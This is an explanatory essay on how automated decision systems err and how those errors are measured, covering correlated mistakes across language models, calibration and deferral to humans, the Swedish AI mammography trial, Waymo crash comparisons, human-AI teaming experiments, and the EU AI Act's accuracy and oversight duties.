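A developer who finds a shared mistake can, in principle, correct it for everyone at once, but improvements mostly helped in cases that other systems already got right. Amazon's system for detecting whether a text is positive or negative improved on one collection of texts between 2020 and 2021, correcting 78 cases that it and its two competitors had all got wrong. But it also made 78 new mistakes in cases where the other two were wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change.

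Shared errors can also reduce the overall quality of decisions, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the applicant ranked second. If they rank the applicants independently, the second firm hires its own first choice unless the first firm has already hired that person. The second firm may therefore hire a good applicant whom the first ranked too low.

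Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 2, 1 and 0, and each firm has its own human evaluator, whose rankings contain random mistakes. If each evaluator puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, the two people hired are worth 2.48 in total on average. If an algorithm that puts the best applicant first 60% of the time is available to both firms, each does better by using it, whatever the other does, but when both use it, the average total falls to 2.47. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions on the rankings, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that has this effect.

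In the example, the loss is less than 1%, and it turns into a gain once the algorithm puts the best applicant first more than about 60.5% of the time. The theorem shows that a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse, not that it usually will. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But overall welfare could be high even if every employer rejected the same few people.

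### Do different language models fail together?

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies.

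The researchers also simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

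Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two chatbot answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one model alone. The vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their mistakes had been independent, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Weaker models shared few of the strong models' mistakes. Adding five of them to a group of six strong models, which included these three, raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% the three reached alone.

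Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). No method of voting or choosing among their answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy. The correlations between pairs of models implied a shared failure rate of only about 2.3%, so even a developer who had measured them would have underestimated the risk. Some of the 17 problems may have wrong answers in the answer key, which would make every good model appear to fail.

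Models may fail together because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed published results with a formula that adjusts for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But the formula estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so a mistake shared by similar models makes a question look hard. When the researchers added more varied models, the excess agreement grew. They could not tell which explanation was correct. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the weaker models instead. The correlation among the strong models hardly changed in one of their two tests and fell slightly in the other.

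The cause matters to a developer who wants to reduce shared errors, but it makes no difference to an applicant whom every model rejects.

People share biases too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies as the reference standard. Both pairs were right or wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. But only the models' overlap differed clearly by skin tone. For the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected under independence, while for the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. Two dermatologists are too few to show much about how doctors' errors overlap in general.

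In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. Part of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because if two forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical even if neither made a mistake. The models also tended to be wrong about the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT. This suggests that they learned some human biases from their training text, though the result rests on only five topics.

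### Changed conditions

Test error applies only to cases like those in the test set, so it can become out of date when the mix of cases changes, even if the model and its error on each kind of case stay the same. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If 10% of the patients are older, its average error is 6.5%. If the hospital opens a geriatric ward and their share rises to 40%, the average error rises to 11%.

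The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can also change. Many US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an evaluation published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Part of the difference in AUC may have arisen because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently.

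In April 2020, the same hospital had turned the alerts off. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues later explained that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and caused many spurious alerts. A fever, for example, was now often a sign of Covid instead of a bacterial infection.

A change can also make a model's probabilities less accurate without affecting how it ranks patients. ADNEX was built from data on 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. In the later test on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, the model still separated malignant from benign tumours well, with an AUC of 0.91. But its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, and there were 434, or 23% more. A hospital monitoring only the AUC would have missed this underestimate.

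### Calibrating a model's probabilities

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) points out that a decision threshold works as intended only if the model is calibrated. If a model gives a group of tumours an 8% chance of malignancy but 16% of them are malignant, a surgeon who uses a 10% threshold to choose between operations will choose the wrong one for those patients.

To check calibration, developers group held-out cases by their predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with how often the event occurred. If the model is wrong in a consistent way, they can correct it with a small second model, fitted to recent cases:

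$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Changing a raises or lowers all the probabilities, and changing b makes them more or less extreme. For ADNEX, with b fixed at 1, Van Calster and colleagues estimated a at 0.81. This multiplies the odds of cancer by about 2.2, so a stated chance of 5% becomes about 11%. A surgeon using the 10% threshold would have chosen the conservative operation for a woman with an uncorrected risk of 5%.

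After the researchers recalibrated the model by fitting both numbers, it detected more of the cancers at the 10% threshold but also raised more false alarms. Its overall accuracy fell, so a developer who judged the recalibration by accuracy would have rejected it. But this is the right trade-off when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't correct a poor ranking. It also needs outcomes for recent patients, which may take months or years to arrive.

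### Handing over uncertain cases

A model with reliable probabilities can pass uncertain cases to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for handing over a case, the model should answer only when the probability of its best answer is at least 1 − d. Below that, the chance of a wrong answer is greater than d, so handing over has the lower expected penalty. If a wrong answer is as bad as five handovers, d is 0.2 and the model should answer only when that probability is at least 80%.

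When misses and false alarms have different losses, the model should refer a case to a doctor if a review has a lower expected loss than both treating and not treating. Suppose the loss is 19 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, and let p be the patient's risk of disease. Not treating has an expected loss of 19p, which is below 0.5 only if p is below 2.6%. Treating has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 only if p is above 50%. The model should therefore clear patients with a risk below 2.6%, recommend treatment for those above 50%, and refer everyone else to a doctor.

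The benefit of handing cases to reviewers depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a calibrated model might be 99% sure of its answers for 400 patients, 95% sure for 300, 80% sure for 200 and 60% sure for 100. It hands over the patients it is least sure about first, and the reviewers are wrong 20% of the time in every group.

| Share handed over | Model's error on the cases it keeps | Error of model and reviewers together |
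|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The model's own error falls every time it keeps fewer cases, but the combined error doesn't. The reviewers do better than the model on the first 10% of cases it hands over. They do only as well as the model on the next 20%, so handing those over adds work without reducing error. After that, the model hands over cases it would have handled better itself. A developer who reports only the middle column can make almost any model look accurate by letting it decline enough cases.

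Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case handed to a reviewer, but the reviewer may be much better at some cases than at others. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which developers train a model on both the correct answers and a person's answers to the same cases. The model learns to predict when that person is likely to be right. If the review itself carries no penalty, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right. For example, a model with a 90% chance of being right should defer to a doctor who is right about such cases 97% of the time, but it should keep a case if its own chance is 70% and the doctor's is 60%.

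This method needs many cases with both a person's answer and a reliable reference standard. What the model learns about one group of doctors may not apply to their successors, or to the same doctors once they see only difficult cases.

Deferring to another model has had little success. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised models graded work and passed some cases to language models. The gains were small, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Chen tried to predict which of 15 models would answer each question correctly. The best of four methods achieved about 9% of the possible improvement over always using the best single model, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true gain could have been zero.

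### When confidence scores are unreliable

All these methods fail on mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, and good average calibration doesn't rule out such mistakes. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions for 1,000 patients, and 900 of them are correct. The predictions could be correct for 95% of an 800-patient majority and only 70% of the other 200. If the model refers cases to a doctor only when its confidence is below 80%, it will keep all 1,000, including the 200 patients who most needed a doctor's attention.

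A model can stay just as confident when conditions change. Some systems look for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far they are from the training examples. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), such methods detect images that are obviously different but struggle with subtle changes in how a hospital takes its X-rays. Those changes can make the model less accurate without being detected.

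The probabilities that language models state in words also need checking. On average, the three models in Spiro's study overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points. Later models may be better calibrated, although tests that reward guessing give developers little reason to train models to express uncertainty.

Agreement among several models is another common substitute for a confidence score. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 company filings for a particular kind of condition in loan agreements. In a sample of filings where all four found nothing, about one in 20 contained such a condition. All 16 misses came from rules the models shared, such as which parts of the filing they received. A system that sent a person only the filings on which the models disagreed would have missed all 16.

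To find confident mistakes, people have to check a random sample of the cases the model handled alone. This takes more work as the mistakes become rarer. If reviewers check 300 such cases and find no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

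## Trials and arguments on replacing human decisions

Test error on old records can't show what happens when people work with a model, or when it runs without them. To find out, someone has to use the system and count the results. Researchers have done this on a large scale for breast cancer screening, where software did part of the work, and for driverless taxis, where it did all of the driving.

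### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers later excluded 19 women. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard in Sweden. With AI, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

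The researchers assigned the women at random, so the two groups differed only by chance. Unlike researchers who study bail decisions, they didn't have to guess what would have happened under the other arrangement.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Some are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew afterwards. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

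| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The cancer news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this outcome. Before it began, the researchers chose 20% as the largest increase in interval cancers they would accept, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. The trial therefore showed non-inferiority, but did not show that AI-supported screening was better.

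The difference in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from extra detections. The published rates imply that screening with AI found about 338 cancers and 82 more appeared in the following two years, compared with 262 and 93 without AI. That is 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer afterwards. Even if 93 had appeared later in both groups, the share found at screening would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. Some of the extra tumours would probably have caused symptoms more than two years later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

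The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or had spread further (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, which makes the figures weak evidence that AI prevents the most dangerous cancers.

Every examination in the trial was read by at least one radiologist, and radiologists decided which women to call back. For most women, the software replaced only the second reader. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%, and AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work. The trial is good evidence for using the software this way in a programme like Sweden's, but it did not test software that clears women without any radiologist.

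### Driverless taxis and the human baseline

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. Its percentages imply roughly these totals, whoever was at fault:

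| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Most of the dispute is about the human crash rate. Waymo calculates it from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis operate, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. A US government study estimated that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. The corrected human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the difference to disappear.

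Researchers outside the company reached a similar conclusion with another method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Companies with driverless cars have to report even a scrape to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of all crash reports about highly automated vehicles, including those with a safety driver, definitely or possibly met this standard.

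On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The comparison covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure matters because a car that avoided crashes by braking unpredictably would probably be rear-ended more often.

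The results for individual cities are much less certain. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction, at 90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix. The two analyses count different crashes in different years, so both could be right. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's low figure may reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes must be reported to the police. If a city's police record few minor crashes, its human drivers will look safer than they are.

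The human crash rate also varies far more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while its own cars have 0.67 and 0.86. The much larger percentage reduction in San Francisco therefore comes mostly from the higher human crash rate there.

Critics also question which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a standard. If sober, attentive drivers in modern cars had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the real figure, because there are no good records of how many miles people drive sober or drunk. Public data on human taxi drivers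 are also too sparse for a comparison.

The best baseline depends on the question. To estimate how many injuries driverless taxis prevent, researchers need to know which drivers the taxis replace, and a ride that would otherwise have been by bus or human-driven taxi doesn't replace an average driver. A regulator deciding how safe a driverless car should be might reasonably choose an alert driver as the standard. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently.

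Three serious crashes are also too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance in that number alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99%. Even hundreds of millions of miles are too few to estimate the effect on deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so at that rate we would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's taxis have covered.

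In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues also limit their result to the vehicles they studied, so it isn't evidence that another company's cars are safe, or that Waymo's would do as well in snow. They add that reading crash descriptions by hand will become impossible as fleets grow, and call for better federal data. Before releasing each version of its software, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough with a separate safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It doesn't treat a lower crash rate as proof that they are safe enough.

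### Keeping a person in charge

Many organisations prefer a middle course, in which a system advises the person who makes the decision. They hope that each will catch the other's mistakes.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. For example, if a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, a team that is right 86% of the time does better than the person but worse than the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks such as writing showed gains. The AI systems in these experiments are now several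 generations old, so the averages describe older systems, but later studies have tried to explain the pattern.

One possible reason is that people count the same evidence twice. A doctor who follows the majority of three independent clues, each right 70% of the time, is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose an AI then gives advice based entirely on the first clue, which adds no new information. If the doctor counts this advice as a fourth clue and tosses a coin to break ties, accuracy falls to 74.2%, because the first clue now has two votes.

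Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a study led from MIT, turn this idea into a general model. Each side has evidence of a certain strength, τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, and stronger evidence means higher accuracy when working alone. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person adds the AI's evidence to their own with a weight of β, where 1 means taking it at face value. The accuracy of the combined judgement depends on the ratio of its average strength to its random variation. For a person who ignores the overlap, the square of that ratio is lower with the AI than without it when

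$$\frac{(\tau_H+\beta\tau_A)^2}{2(\tau_H+\beta^2\tau_A+2\beta\lambda\tau_A)} < \frac{\tau_H}{2}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \tau_A < \frac{\beta+2\lambda-2}{\beta}\,\tau_H$$

If β is 1 and the overlap is 90%, the AI makes the person less accurate whenever its evidence is less than 80% as strong as the person's. If the overlap is 50% or less, it never does. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar model and concludes that withholding a weak AI's advice is sometimes best.

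However, double counting can do little harm in this model. If a person is right 76% of the time alone and takes the AI's evidence at face value, double counting can't lower their accuracy below about 74.7%.

*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's news article about the study, emphasises that people can do worse if they don't realise that the AI is repeating what they already know. The paper's experimental data show a different problem, which is that people gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Across 2,199 such cases, their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap between the workers' information and the AI's was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b. The workers gave the AI's evidence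 a weight of about 0.29, and at that weight the overlap would have to exceed 86% before counting the shared information twice could do any harm.

The workers' main mistake was trusting the better AI, GPT-4o, too little. Workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time, but GPT-4o alone would have been right 88.4%. When the two disagreed, the workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of cases. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still no better than the AI alone. With the weaker Llama model, the workers were about as accurate as the AI, and the simulated rule would have lowered their accuracy by 1.4 points. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

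### When advice replaces "I don't know"

A person in charge is most useful when the system is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that situation, with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows how often participants declined.

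| Experiment | No payment, no AI | No payment, AI | Payment, no AI | Payment, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to the AI made people almost entirely unwilling to say "I don't know", whether they asked for its advice or simply saw it. When unpaid, participants were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Their average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

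Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, it reduced the number of times they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised their accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining questions, but found no sign of this. Even so, the paid participants with AI would have lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without it, and would have done much better to decline every question.

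These experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose both the questions and a model that would fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, people who stop saying "I don't know" will mostly be right to do so. But a reviewer employed to catch the other 5% has to reject fluent wrong answers, which most participants failed to do. Doctors and judges might do better in their own fields than online workers answering film questions for small sums, but that needs testing.

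Warning people about a system's limits may not change their decisions. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires courts to attach to COMPAS scores had no significant effect on the decisions of participants who read them. The Swedish trial did not have to predict such reactions, because it measured the results of radiologists and software working together.

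### The argument that refusal has victims

Supporters of replacement argue that refusing a system with fewer errors doesn't avoid harm, because the human errors continue. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of US state road safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo estimated from its data up to December 2025 that its fleet, then driving over four million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping a fleet of that size off the road for a year would mean about 46 more such crashes. A regulator considering a delay can easily overlook the people who would be hurt, because nobody can name them, but their injuries would be just as serious as those caused by driverless cars.

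Simulations of bail decisions in New York suggested that a model could greatly reduce the number of people in jail with no increase in missed court dates. The argument for using such a model is that a court that rejects it because it sometimes makes mistakes is choosing to jail people who would have returned to court.

The second argument is about equal treatment. Solove and Matsumi quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that algorithms can eliminate "noise", the unwanted variation between judgements of similar cases. For example, an asylum seeker's outcome can depend on whether the judge is strict or lenient. An algorithm that gives the same answer to the same facts removes that element of chance. Sunstein also argues that algorithms can counteract the biases that come from mental shortcuts, because they don't take them.

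A model is also easier to examine than a person. An auditor can run it on 10,000 past cases, change only the defendant's neighbourhood, and count how many predictions change. Nobody can do this with a judge, and the reason a judge sincerely gives may have had little to do with the decision.

Supporters can also accept that a prediction doesn't settle a question of values. A legislature could decide how high a risk of flight justifies jail, and the model would only estimate the risk. At present, each judge applies a threshold that voters never see, whereas a written threshold would be open to public debate.

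The case for replacing human decisions is strongest for driving. People agree that a crash is bad, most serious crashes are recorded, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers is so large that no plausible correction would remove it. For bail, the case depends on simulations that assume courts would follow the model exactly, and the experiments on advice give good reason to doubt that people will use a system as its designers intend.

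### The argument for reasons, challenge and the right target

Solove and Matsumi agree that human judgement is often bad, but they object to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the inference that machines would decide better because people have faults. They discuss decisions about people, such as sentencing, hiring and university admissions, and generally leave out technical uses such as driving.

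Solove and Matsumi mainly object that many of these decisions have no correct answer, so no one can count the errors. Whether a defendant committed a crime is a question of fact, but how long the sentence should be depends on the purpose of punishment, which people disagree about. A model can predict whether the defendant will reoffend, but it can't determine how much that prediction should affect the sentence. Solove and Matsumi fear that a court with a precise-looking number for one consideration will give less weight to others that are harder to measure, such as remorse or mercy. The sentence can also change the outcome that the model predicts, because prison may make a person more or less likely to reoffend.

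They also argue that consistency can make bias worse, because an applicant can't escape a prejudice that every employer's system shares.

The computer scientists Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more technical case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use that name for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and make a decision about the person on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems as case studies, COMPAS among them, and found that the same set of problems applied to all eight:

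- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The data may not measure the outcome that matters, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
- The people the system judges may differ from those in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
- Unequal results for different groups may have causes that no adjustment to the model can remove.
- People often can't challenge the decision effectively.
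- People may change their behaviour to suit the system.

Some of these problems come from prediction error and would shrink with better data, but the first would remain even if the predictions were perfect. If a model identified everyone who will miss a court date, a court could jail them, but many people miss court because they forget or can't get there. In a randomised trial in New York, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found in 2020 that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21% among people summoned for minor offences. A comparison between a model and a judge who can both choose only jail or release would leave out reminders. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful, instead of critics having to prove that it is.

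The right to challenge a decision also has value apart from accuracy. If a judge jails a defendant for missing an earlier hearing, the defendant can reply that they were in hospital that day. A risk score that combines many facts gives the defendant much less to answer, beyond checking that the facts are right. In *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, the defendant objected that the COMPAS risk score used statistics about other people's reoffending. The court allowed the score, reasoning that it only gave the judge more complete information. If people tend to defer to such scores, requiring that a score only inform the judge's decision protects defendants less than it seems to.

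Supporters of replacement reply that judges also generalise from other people they have seen, and that the reasons judges give may not be their real ones. A simple points system, like the equal-weight formulas that did so well against experts, can show a defendant which facts counted and by how much. Supporters also argue that if decisions with fuller reasons jail more people who would have returned to court, those people are harmed for the sake of the principle. The critics' case is therefore strongest where people dispute the target, as in sentencing, and weaker where everyone accepts the target and a transparent rule comes close to it.

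### Which disagreements error data could settle

The two sides often disagree about both facts and values. Better counts of errors could settle some of the factual disputes, but only if researchers collect the right data.

| Disagreement | Could data on errors settle it? |
|---|---|
| Do driverless taxis crash less than sober, attentive drivers? | Yes, with mileage records for such drivers |
| Does AI-supported screening save lives? | Yes, with longer follow-up of deaths and unnecessary treatment |
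| Does a human reviewer improve a system's decisions? | Yes, with a trial of the person, the system and both together |
| Would defendants in jail have come back to court? | Only partly, unless courts release some of them at random |
| Is a reminder better than jail for people likely to miss court? | Not with prediction errors alone; it takes a trial of both responses and a judgement about liberty |
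| How high a risk justifies jail? | No |
| Does a person have a right to reasons that they can challenge? | No, though data could show what the right costs |

Human review is a good candidate for such a trial because people disagree about whether reviewers would catch a system's errors or simply approve its answers. Researchers could insert known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work, then count how many the reviewer corrects and how many right answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The result would apply only to that task and that kind of reviewer, but an organisation needs this information before it relies on human review as a safeguard.

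For the last two rows, a lower error rate can change the trade-offs in a choice but doesn't settle it. If a model could halve the number of people whom courts jail needlessly, a society that insisted on human judges would be needlessly jailing twice as many people as it would with the model. It could still decide that the principle of having human judges justified that harm.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

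The EU's AI Act makes parts of both arguments legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and helping judges. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lives. Developers must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require developers to show that a system makes fewer mistakes than people do. A hiring system and an exam marker could therefore have very different error rates and both comply, if each rate were appropriate to the system's purpose.

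Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The qualification matters because no large collection of labels is perfect. The duty applies to the data rather than the model's fit, so it does not require zero training error. Developers must also manage how they label and clean their data and look for gaps in it, such as hospital records that miss readmissions to other hospitals.

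The Act also requires human oversight. Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments on AI advice suggest that people may still rely on a system too much even when they know of this tendency and can override the output. For many high-risk systems, Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Driverless cars come under separate EU rules for approving vehicles, so most of these duties don't apply to them directly.

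The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The original Act placed many medical devices in this second group.
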